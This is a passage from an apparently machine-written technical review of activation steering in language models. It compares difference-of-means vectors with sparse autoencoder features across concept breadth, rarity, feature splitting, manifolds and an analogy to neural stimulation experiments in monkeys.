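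The number of sub-topics doesn't explain much either. The media concept, which includes books, academic papers and news articles, had best scores of 59.6, 87.6 and 69.8 on the three models in the table. The Golden Gate Bridge, with essentially no sub-topics, had 61.4, 81.9 and 66.1. Google, a single company with many products, scored higher than both on all three models.

### A thousand concept vectors

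With 20 concepts, a few unusual ones can change the average, so a much larger collection would help. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed differences of means for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each concept was defined by contrast with its opposite, as in "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" (exploiting a reward system without doing the task). For every pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one about the opposite side that had the same setting and characters, so that these would cancel when the means were subtracted.

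They steered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters towards each side of 1,035 pairs and scored the replies from 0 to 2 with AxBench's formula. At each model's best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. Differences of means averaged 0.239 in AxBench, so this seems a large improvement, especially since each model used the same layer and strength for every concept.

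Much of it probably comes from an easier test. AxBench used everyday requests unrelated to the concept, while Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts on the theme of each pair, such as whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances for "hardiness" and "helplessness". Even an unsteered reply to such a prompt can easily lean towards one side and score well. In a smaller test of 20 pairs on Qwen, the average score was already 1.19 at the weakest strength and rose only to 1.35 at five times that strength, which suggests that unsteered replies would already have scored well. Strong steering also damaged the text. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's replies were highly repetitive when steered towards the second concept in each pair.

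Scherbakov and colleagues report how consistent each direction is, but not how steering scores vary with breadth. Some very broad concepts are among the least consistent. Egoism and altruism, truthfulness and lying, and loyalty and betrayal are all in the slowest 5% of pairs to converge, meaning vectors from separate sets of stories agreed less than usual. The best simple predictor of convergence speed was how similar the wording was in stories about each side of a pair. Truthful and lying characters use much the same vocabulary, so averaging their stories leaves less difference between them.

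When the prompt format changed, for example from presenting the story as the user's text to presenting it as the assistant's, the directions for concepts about how to produce an answer, such as verbosity or working backward from the goal, rotated most. Those for emotional and moral concepts, such as comforting and tormenting, hardly moved. Formality and verbosity are both broad matters of style, but formality was among the most stable pairs and verbosity among the least. The number of stories a concept needed was at most weakly correlated with how much its direction rotated between formats, with correlations between -0.13 and 0.13. "Directional consistency" therefore covers more than one property, and neither of the two measured here depended clearly on breadth.

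The vectors also overlap heavily. In Qwen, six shared directions account for 64% of the vectors' combined squared length when each vector is scaled to length one. The largest of these directions broadly separates good from bad. In Llama, the vector for "earning trust" as opposed to "breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with the good-versus-bad direction. A vector for a fairly specific concept can be mostly a mixture of very broad ones.

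This can make it hard to judge whether steering a narrow concept has worked. If a vector for earning trust makes a reply warmer and more positive, a judge who looks only for trust may give it full marks, even if a general vector for goodness would have had the same effect. Scherbakov and colleagues showed that each vector is reproducible enough to tell it from its nearest neighbour. But they did not remove the six shared directions and steer with what was left, which would show whether the specific part of each vector has any effect of its own.

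### What breadth adds to directional consistency

No one has fitted steerability to breadth and directional consistency together, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that breadth adds little. In Robertson and colleagues' results, a concept's granularity is related to its best score within every model, but whether it is a subject or a manner is not. If anything, subjects do slightly better than their granularity would suggest.

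Braun's 36 datasets are similar in kind and roughly equal in abstraction, yet some were much easier to steer than others. Directional agreement predicted which ones were easy.

A third piece of evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained a classifier to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong from how it changed the activations at the first few generated tokens. The classifier's input did not include the concept's level, meaning whether it was a format, a behaviour or a persona. For difference-of-means vectors, its accuracy (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.80 on concepts in its training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 concepts that were not. Measurements of direction were the most informative, such as how closely the change followed the steering vector after later layers had processed it. Adding the concept's level might have improved the predictions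 further, but they did not test this.

However, consistent activation differences do not guarantee that a concept is easy to steer. The differences for "ends with 'In conclusion'" could all point the same way, and adding their average at every token would still be a poor way to get one phrase at the end of a reply. For formats like this, it matters whether the concept applies throughout the text or only at one point. Adding a sparse feature at every token would have the same problem, and steering only the right tokens might fix it for both methods.

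The number of sub-topics is the least tested sense of breadth, but it matters most for the argument from companions. A direct test would steer a series of nested concepts, such as landmarks, bridges and the Golden Gate Bridge, using both a difference of means and an SAE feature, with an equal search over layers and strengths for each method. If the SAE feature improved relative to the difference of means as the concepts narrowed, even after the comparison texts were balanced for companions such as San Francisco, breadth would matter in a way that existing studies have not been able to detect.

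## Whether common concepts are easier to steer than rare ones

A narrow concept can be common. Google is a single company, but its name appears all over the internet. Rarity could make a concept hard to steer in three ways. The language model may have learned the concept badly, which would be a problem for any steering method. The SAE may have no feature for it, which matters only for sparse steering. The researcher may have too few examples to average, which matters only for a difference of means.

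### Rare facts in the model's training

The best evidence about the model's own training comes from a study of factual relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. Two of their three models were versions of OLMo, whose training text is public. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of that text and counted how often each subject and object, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, appeared in the same training sequence.

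For each relation, they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation. Let *s* be the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and *o* the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. The map is

*o* ≈ W*s* + *b*

They estimated W from eight example facts. They computed the Jacobian from *s* to *o* for each fact, averaged the eight Jacobians, and rescaled the result by a constant chosen for each relation. The vector *b* is the average, over the same facts, of *o* minus the Jacobian times *s*.

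Running the map backwards gives the change to *s* that should replace one answer with another:

Δ*s* = W⁺(*o*′ − *o*)

where *o*′ is the final activation for the new answer and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. If the map is good, adding Δ*s* to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model answer that he plays the guitar. The share of such edits that work is called causality.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. It averaged over 90% once the pairs in a relation occurred together more than about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held at checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training, so how often the pairs have occurred together seems to matter more than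 how far training has progressed.

Models are more likely to get common facts right, which could explain part of the correlation. But OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while only 44% of edits to this relation worked. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model had apparently learned these facts without representing them all with a single linear map. Only one other relation, between products and companies, had a similar gap, and its pairs also rarely occurred together.

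Editing facts in this way differs from steering with a difference of means, because the map gives a different change for every pair of answers, while a difference of means is one vector for all inputs. An edit can replace one answer in a factual sentence without making the model bring up guitars in an unrelated conversation. Merullo and colleagues also left non-factual associations for later work, so their thresholds may not apply to tones or personas. Their work is still relevant to steering because it suggests that a model represents common relations more consistently across subjects, and consistent directions tend to be easier to steer.

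Two studies address the question more directly by steering models at different stages of training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that anger and fear became steerable at earlier checkpoints than surprise, disgust and sadness. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors for persona traits worked early in the training of Apertus-8B, but those from later checkpoints were generally better at steering the finished chat model. Vectors for "evil" from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on that model. These results suggest that more exposure to a concept makes it easier to steer, but more training improves a model in many ways, and sadness is not obviously a rarer subject than fear.

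### Why a dictionary misses rare concepts

Training an SAE reduces its average error, which favours common concepts. If a concept is present on a share *p* of tokens with strength *a*, and no other feature represents it, leaving it out adds about *pa*² to the average squared error. Leaving out a concept that appears on one token in a thousand therefore adds 10,000 times as much error as leaving out an equally strong concept that appears on one token in 10 million. The rare concept would need to be 100 times as strong to add the same error.

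Rare concepts are at a disadvantage because a dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry for a common concept improves the total more. The sparsity penalty does not cause this. The penalty for using the feature averages *pλ*, so an entry for the concept improves the total by *p*(*a*² − *λ*), and rarity reduces the penalty and the benefit by the same proportion.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether concepts had their own features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model prompts that each named a concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model describe what each feature responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

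They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three of their dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

where a live feature is one that is active at least once in 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million features but only about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features.

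Expanding an SAE's dictionary from 12 million to a billion live features would take about 7,000 times as much compute if, as some researchers suggest, the SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature. The training text would then have to grow in proportion to the dictionary. Because compute depends on the product of the two, it would grow with the square of the dictionary's size.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude's training text, so they could not tell whether a missing concept was too rare for the SAE to learn or too rare for the model to learn. Claude's ability to list the boroughs suggests that the SAE missed concepts the model had learned. However, OLMo could name constellations without a simple linear map for them, so a correct answer does not prove that the model has a clean direction for the concept.

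Dictionaries in steering experiments are often much smaller. If the rule held for 16,384 features, the threshold would be about one token in 16,000, and most named people and places would have no feature of their own. This estimate extrapolates far below the dictionary sizes tested. AxBench could not have revealed the problem, because it took every concept from an existing feature.

### Training a dictionary for rare concepts

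One remedy is to change the SAE's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on a topic, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and continue training an ordinary SAE on them. A concept that is rare in general text can be common in these passages. For physics, a sample of 9,200 tokens yielded 13.9 million tokens of training text.

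The logit lens gives a list of the top ten tokens for each feature in the specialised SAE, which indicates what the SAE learned. More of the rare words in physics papers appeared on at least one of these lists than for an SAE whose training continued on general text.

They also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE rebuilds worst:

(1/*t*) log((1/*N*) Σ e^(*tL*ᵢ))

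Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*. When *t* is near zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss. For losses of 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, but the tilted loss at *t* = 2 is about 3.5. Tilting brought in more rare words but made features broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as giving up some control for better coverage, which is a poor trade for steering.

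The main practical test repeated the experiment on professions and gender with Pythia-70M. The table gives the classifier's accuracy (%) on the group it classified least accurately, after gender-related features were removed from it.

| | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0 | 88.5 |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| One eighth of the dictionary | 48.6 | 78.8 |
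| One eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1 | 88.5 |

Specialised training clearly helps when the dictionary is too small for the task. With a full dictionary, retraining the classifier removed nearly all the advantage. Gender is one of the most common concepts in biographies, so the experiment tests a dictionary suited to a topic rather than steering towards a rare concept.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) change the learning rule instead. For an isolated feature that is active on a share *p* of inputs, the average update to its decoder direction is proportional to *p*, so errors in a rare feature take longer to correct. Their method, BeFOND, divides out this factor. They prove that, under idealised conditions, rare and common features then improve at the same rate.

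The gap in training time between the slowest and fastest directions depends on the optimiser. If there are 16,384 features and each one's frequency is proportional to one over the square root of its rank, the paper's formulas give a gap of at least 128 times for plain gradient descent. For Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, a simplified analysis gives a factor of at least 11.

BeFOND was better than the other SAEs at detecting the rarest quarter of features in artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed this type of test in *SynthSAEBench*, and they specified the features themselves, so the results are easy to check. But even their rarest features are active on roughly one input in 2,000, and in this version of the test the dictionary had an entry for every feature. A real dictionary has too few entries, and the concepts it misses can be thousands of times rarer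 than those features.

On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND was also better at changing one attribute of an entity while preserving the others, scoring 0.827 compared with 0.748 for the best alternative trained on the same 50 million tokens. Vafaii and colleagues don't break this result down by concept frequency. A concept at Templeton and colleagues' threshold of one in 12 million tokens would appear only about four times in 50 million tokens, regardless of the learning rule.

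### Firing rate and steering effect

If a rare concept has a feature, we have little reason to expect its rarity alone to weaken steering. Adding a decoder direction at a given strength changes the activation in the same way however often the feature is normally active. Rarity should matter only indirectly, for instance if the SAE learned a poor direction from few examples. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that were active least often were the least likely to reappear in a second training run.

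*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* provides the most direct test. It steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently steering a feature changed the output scores across contexts, and how many later features it disturbed. In the three models with full published results, predictions from firing rate alone had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.12 with consistency and −0.05 to 0.14 with the number of disturbed features. A larger set of predictors, including the geometry of the decoder directions and their direct effect on output scores, reached 0.38 to 0.61.

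This is good evidence that firing rate is a poor predictor of steerability among fairly common features. The experiment measured firing on 2,048 short passages and left out features that were almost never active, so it provides little evidence about concepts found once in a million tokens. It also didn't test whether the steered text expressed the concept.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest steering strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, 59 of the 75 features were never active on a reference set of 99 prompts, yet 73 of the 75 raised the refusal rate by that much. A feature apparently doesn't need to be active on prompts of a certain kind to change how the model answers them.

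However, Khan and colleagues had already discarded features with little effect on the output, and a feature that is inactive on 99 prompts may still be common elsewhere. The number of inactive features is also puzzling, because the researchers had ranked features by how much more often each was active on prompts of this kind than on neutral text. They call one analysis an activation-frequency baseline, but it tests whether the change in refusals at a strength of 1 predicts the strength needed, not whether firing rate does.

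Chemical elements would make a better test. They are about equally narrow, but some appear in text far more often than others, so steering towards each would separate the effect of frequency from that of breadth.

Rarity can also make it harder to pick the right feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features of image models to labelled concepts, but none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed such a bird.

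### Rare concepts with plenty of examples

A concept that is rare in ordinary text need not be rare in a researcher's examples, because a language model can write as many passages about a London borough as about sadness. AxBench includes its usual 72 texts even for terms for connections in electrical circuits, an obscure entry that *Steerable by Design* (2026) quotes from its list. However, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the 8 billion tokens used to train the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries.

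Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering still worked with far fewer examples, only ten texts that showed the concept and ten that did not. Their concepts included joy and evil, which appear many times in any language model's training data, so the result doesn't show that ten examples are enough for a concept the model has barely learned.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose, as one would expect from sampling noise. Adding comparison texts, which are easy to find for any concept, only partly makes up for having few concept examples, because any peculiarities of those examples stay in the vector.

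Rare concepts are a problem for the case for sparse features. Models are expected to keep these concepts in superposition, so supporters recommend a dictionary for them, but they are also the concepts a dictionary is most likely to miss. Anyone with enough sample text to train a specialised SAE also has roughly what they need for a difference of means. Sparse features are therefore most likely to have an advantage in a middle range, where a concept is rare enough to share dimensions with other concepts but common enough to have its own feature. The Golden Gate Bridge, whose feature came from the 34-million-feature dictionary, may well be in this range.

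Below that range, there may be many concepts that can be steered only with a dense direction. For OLMo 7B, 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens is one per 2 billion tokens, about 170 times rarer than the threshold for Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. The exact ratio means little, since one figure counts pairs of names and the other counts single words in a different model. But a gap this large suggests that a model can consistently represent some concepts that are far too rare to have a feature in a dictionary of practical size.

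## Whether one concept is spread over several sparse features

A large dictionary may split a common concept, such as mathematics or sadness, across many features that each cover only part of it. Clamping one of these features would then steer the model towards that part alone. Some failures of sparse steering could come from using only one of a concept's features.

### How a dictionary divides a concept

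Dictionaries divide a concept among several features in two ways. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one, as when a mathematics feature is replaced by features for algebra and geometry. In absorption, the general feature remains, but a more specific feature activates in its place on some inputs. For example, one SAE's feature for words beginning with "S" did not activate on "short" because a more specific feature did.

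The sparsity penalty encourages both splitting and absorption. Let *m*, *a* and *g* be orthogonal unit vectors for mathematics, algebra and geometry. Suppose the activation is *m* + *a* for algebra texts, *m* + *g* for geometry texts and *m* for other mathematical texts. A dictionary with entries for *m*, *a* and *g* needs two active features to rebuild the activation for an algebra or geometry text. A dictionary with entries for *m*, *m* + *a* and *m* + *g* rebuilds every activation equally well with one active feature, so training favours it. The algebra and geometry features have then absorbed part of the mathematics concept, because the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra and geometry texts. If other mathematical texts are rare, the dictionary may have no entry for *m*, which leaves the concept split between the algebra and geometry features.

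For steering, what matters is how closely a vector points along *m*:

| Steering vector | Direction | Cosine with *m* |
|---|---|---|
| General feature after absorption | *m* | 1 |
| Algebra feature | *m* + *a* | 0.71 |
| Algebra and geometry features added | 2*m* + *a* + *g* | 0.82 |
| Ten such sub-topic features added | 10*m* + ten others | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, half algebra and half geometry | *m* + *a*/2 + *g*/2 | 0.82 |

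Absorption does little harm here because the general feature's decoder direction is still exact. It mainly makes the feature hard to find, since a search for features active on mathematical texts could easily miss it. Splitting is worse because no single feature has the direction for mathematics as a whole. Adding the split features' directions together helps, but a difference of means over a balanced mix of texts gives the same direction without a dictionary.

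*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested the mechanism on a tiny SAE with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE's general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature's decoder direction became the sum of both directions. The general feature's decoder direction stayed correct.

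They also found splitting in Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE had separate features for tokens beginning with capital "L" and lowercase "l". In the "short" example, the word's own feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones.

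These experiments measured which features detect a concept and what happens when one feature is removed. They show that dictionaries divide concepts among features, but they did not test steering, so they don't show how often this makes clamping fail. Jørgensen and Hansen did get good results from single features, after searching for concepts that matched a single feature well.

### Adding a feature's neighbours

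If splitting scatters a concept over several features, combining related features should improve steering. Liu, Wang and Zou tested this in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026). They started from four existing methods that score each feature by how differently it behaves on texts with and without the target behaviour. Each method keeps the *k* highest-scoring features, with *k* between 100 and 1,500, and adds up their decoder directions, weighted by average activation. It subtracts the directions of features that are more active on texts without the behaviour.

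Their change fills the *k* places in another way:

1. Take the 2*k* highest-scoring features as a pool.
2. Starting with the highest score, add a feature to a core set, along with the features in the pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosines with its own. They tried 3 to 12 neighbours per core feature.
3. Continue down the ranking until there are *k* features in total.
4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine with any core feature.

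They tested this on three tasks: answering from the given context instead of from memory, writing positive text, and avoiding toxic text. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of method, task and model, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average). On the larger Gemma 3 12B, success rates rose in 11 of 12 combinations, with an average gain of about one point.

The table gives success rates (%) for a difference of means and for the best of the four SAE methods.

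| Model and task | Difference of means | Best SAE method | Best with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, context | 63.6 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, context | 60.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 70.8 | 73.8 | 75.5 |

Sums of sparse features outperformed the difference of means in five of the six rows, mostly by much more than the neighbours added. Sentiment and toxicity are broad concepts, so this is evidence against the idea that dense directions suit broad concepts and sparse features suit narrow ones. But the comparison favours the SAE methods, because Liu and colleagues describe tuning the number of features for each of them, which also changes the length of the vector, and don't describe tuning the strength for the difference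 of means. The 85.3 is also doubtful, because they report that this method's unusually high scores on the same model and task came from incoherent output, which is rarely toxic.

Similarity between features seems to matter, since replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points in one test. It is less clear that the neighbours are pieces of a split concept. In the examples that Liu and colleagues list, the three most similar pairs, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.54, have unrelated descriptions. In one pair, the first feature is described as differing values in relationships and the second as coding errors. Pairs with related descriptions, such as anger and profanity, have cosines of only 0.19 to 0.28. The descriptions could be wrong, but if they are right, the method may work for some reason other than reuniting a split concept.

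Since the smallest sum had 100 features, the study also can't show that several features succeed where one fails.

### Steering with 64 neurons

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026) also combines many small units, but uses neurons rather than SAE features. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues change individual numbers inside the attention heads, before each head writes its result to the residual stream. For each neuron, they compute the difference in average activation between examples with and without the target behaviour, then estimate how much that change would help produce the right output. They start with the most promising neurons and repeatedly adjust which ones to change and by how much.

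Changing 64 neurons spread over many layers steered both Gemma models toward AxBench's concepts about as well as the dense baselines did. Changing as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions worked about as well as more recent dense methods.

They also tested 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, changing 64 neurons gave average accuracies of 87 to 98%, compared with 33 to 63% for a dense vector at its best layer. Without the repeated adjustment, changing 64 neurons gave only 53 to 73%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from searching for changes that work together, and no such search was done for the dense vector.

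Even a small set of neurons also has a dense effect on the residual stream, because each neuron writes to thousands of its coordinates through fixed weights. Changing several neurons in one layer by fixed amounts therefore adds one ordinary dense vector, apart from any rescaling. The method adds a different such vector at each of several layers.

Many of these neurons are also shared between concepts. Ernst and colleagues looked at 150 concepts that they had steered successfully in the larger Gemma model, using a set of 256 neurons for each concept. Each of 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so at least a quarter of a typical set seems to help with steering in general.

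### Whether a mean difference is a sum of sparse features

One can also ask whether a difference of means is itself made of sparse features. Because decoding is a weighted sum, any difference of means can be written as

*v* = Σ (mean *z*_f⁺ − mean *z*_f⁻) *d*_f + (mean *e*⁺ − mean *e*⁻)

where *z*_f⁺ and *z*_f⁻ are feature *f*'s activations on texts with and without the concept, *d*_f is its decoder direction, and *e* is the SAE's rebuilding error. Apart from the error, then, the answer is yes for any two sets of texts. What remains open is how many terms matter, and whether the error contains something that steering needs.

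The shortcut of passing *v* itself through the SAE to see which features become active is misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), which they computed from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B.

One problem is that the encoder's offset learns to cancel a large component that ordinary activations share. A steering vector made by subtracting one average from another lacks this component, so the offset activates features by itself. The most active feature had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and four of the top five features were the same for both. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the shared component.

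The other problem is that a difference can have negative coefficients, but an SAE's activations can't be negative. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The SAE sets such features to zero and may activate others in their place. In one case, a feature that should have had a negative coefficient had a cosine of −0.82 with a second feature. The SAE activated the second feature, although it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

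Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two sets of texts separately and subtracting the results, which gives the coefficients in the formula above. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* lists eight later studies that build steering vectors from such comparisons. Its own method adds features one at a time, with positive or negative weights, choosing each by what it contributes given the features already included. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors made from 100 features beat a written instruction for five of the seven types of question.

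*Line of Sight* (2025) searches for a short weighted sum of decoder directions that has a high cosine with a given vector, without using the encoder. It does this in models that handle both images and text. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best 100 out of 16,384 random directions would already give a cosine of about 0.5, so a close match is evidence about the model only if the SAE's dictionary does clearly better than a random one.

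Another approach is to train a new SAE on the differences between activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from medical questions and answers with the most similar activation from general instructions, then subtracted one from the other. Their SAE had only 16 features, with about four active at a time. It had no decoder offset, so the features had to account for the whole difference.

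They steered with each entry and had a language model describe the effect. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four entries remained after filtering: cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications. To measure consistency, they asked a model to name the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 replies, then computed the cosine similarity between the answers. It averaged 0.33 for the four entries and 0.21 for the difference of means.

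Hiramatsu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means entangles several concepts. But a vector for medicine should lead to diseases in one reply and laboratory mice in another, so a low score is partly to be expected from a broad concept. They acknowledge that their filtering also explains some of the improvement. When they replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors without any sparsity, they got several similar directions, along with less relevant ones such as climate change. The difference of means does seem to have separable parts, though separating them doesn't always require sparsity.

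### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts have more than one dimension, whereas splitting and absorption assume that each concept has one true direction, even if the dictionary misses it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and found that its activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds.

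Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. The vector from Wednesday to Thursday moves Wednesday to Thursday, but adding it to Sunday gives a point outside the circle, 1.32 from the centre, and the nearest day is Saturday. No fixed steering vector can move every day to the next one. That takes a rotation in the plane of the circle, so the direction of the steering vector has to depend on the current day.

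Getting the model to say "Thursday" is easier, because one direction is enough. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the average activation for Thursday minus the average for the other six days points from the centre towards Thursday. Adding enough of this direction makes Thursday the nearest day from any starting point, although it also moves the activation outside the circle. Whether a concept needs several directions therefore depends on what the researcher wants to do with it.

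An SAE could represent such a curve with a small, fixed group of features that together span its plane, or it could "tile" the curve, with each feature responding to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than it had dimensions, and the features overlapped. In the case of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade.

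Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single features is often brittle, since pushing on one feature moves the activation off the curve. This is plausible, but their steering experiment used average activations, not SAE features. They moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This result supports steering between several averages, which doesn't require a dictionary of sparse features.

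Their results also cast doubt on using the cosine between decoder directions to find related features, as Liu and colleagues do, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, grouping the features by cosine gave the wrong groups. Grouping them by statistics on which features are often or rarely active together worked much better.

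### How many directions, and chosen how

Adding several sparse features at one layer with fixed weights is the same as adding a single vector, so a concept that a dictionary has split into many features may still need only one direction. "Dense or sparse" is therefore a poor way to describe the choice between these methods.

Steering uses more than one direction only if the push differs between tokens or layers:

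| Method | Directions at one layer | How researchers choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | One | Averages over labelled examples |
| Single SAE feature | One | Label, activity or effect on the output |
| Fixed sum of SAE features | One | Differences in activity, sometimes with neighbours |
| Clamping several SAE features | Up to one per feature | Any of the ways of choosing SAE features |
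| Distributed Sparse Interventions | One, but different at each layer | Search for the best effect on the output |
| Moving between points on a curve | Two or more | Averages for each value of the concept |

Clamping several features can move tokens in different directions, depending on which features are already active on each token, so it belongs with the methods that can use more than one direction. It would suit a concept split across several features better than adding a fixed sum of their directions, but none of the experiments above compares the two.

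It is more useful to ask how many directions a method uses and how researchers choose them. So far, the evidence that the choice matters is much stronger than the evidence that the number does. On AxBench, a trained direction easily outscored an averaged one. Refining the set of 64 neurons raised accuracy by 23 to 34 points on Llama and Qwen. Using several directions is well supported for operations such as moving a date forward by a day, but mostly untested for the topics, tones and personas that people usually steer. A sparse dictionary can still help researchers choose, because it lists candidate directions they can inspect, combine or leave out.

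## What stimulating neurons in the brain shows

To test whether some brain cells affect what an animal perceives, neuroscientists can pass electric current through a small region, which activates most of the cells near the electrode, or use light to activate particular cells. Current works well in areas where cells with similar roles are neighbours. By analogy, steering a language model with the difference of means, which pushes on many units at once, may be enough when the model's code is organised so that the push moves mostly relevant units. Otherwise, sparse features may be needed to pick out the relevant units. The animal experiments fit this hypothesis fairly well as a description of brains, but they provide little evidence in favour of sparse features.

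### How a population of neurons represents something

A neuron communicates by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, fire most for one kind of stimulus. A direction-selective neuron, for example, has a preferred direction of motion and fires less as the motion turns away from it. The firing of one such neuron does not reliably indicate direction, because it is noisy and also depends on things like speed. In a population code, the brain represents a quantity through the joint activity of many neurons with different preferences.

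*Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (Kalaska, 2019) reviews research on how the cortex controls movement. It describes the activity of *n* recorded neurons as a point in an *n*-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron. A language model's activation vector can be described the same way. Stimulating some of the neurons raises their firing rates, which moves the point much as a steering vector moves an activation.

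A toy model shows why the arrangement of the cells matters. Suppose each stimulated neuron adds an arrow of length one, pointing in its preferred direction, to the motion the animal perceives. If an electrode activates 100 neurons that all prefer upward motion, the arrows add up to an upward arrow of length 100. If it activates 100 neurons with random preferences, the arrows mostly cancel, leaving one of length about 9 in an arbitrary direction. If an experimenter could choose among 400 neurons with random preferences and activated only the 100 or so that prefer directions within 45 degrees of upward, the total would have a length of about 90.

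### Electric current where similar cells are neighbours

The classic electrical stimulation experiments stimulated the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey brain. More than 90% of MT neurons are selective for the direction of motion. They are arranged in columns of neurons that share a preferred direction, which shifts in an orderly way from one column to the next.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of motion in a patch of dots. A set percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right.

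Before stimulating neurons, the researchers checked that MT mattered for this task. After they destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of it, a monkey needed 3 to 8 times the percentage of coherent dots to do the task, but could still judge stationary patterns as well as before. They also recorded from 60 single neurons and calculated how well an observer could do the task using each neuron's spikes and those of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, this observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's.

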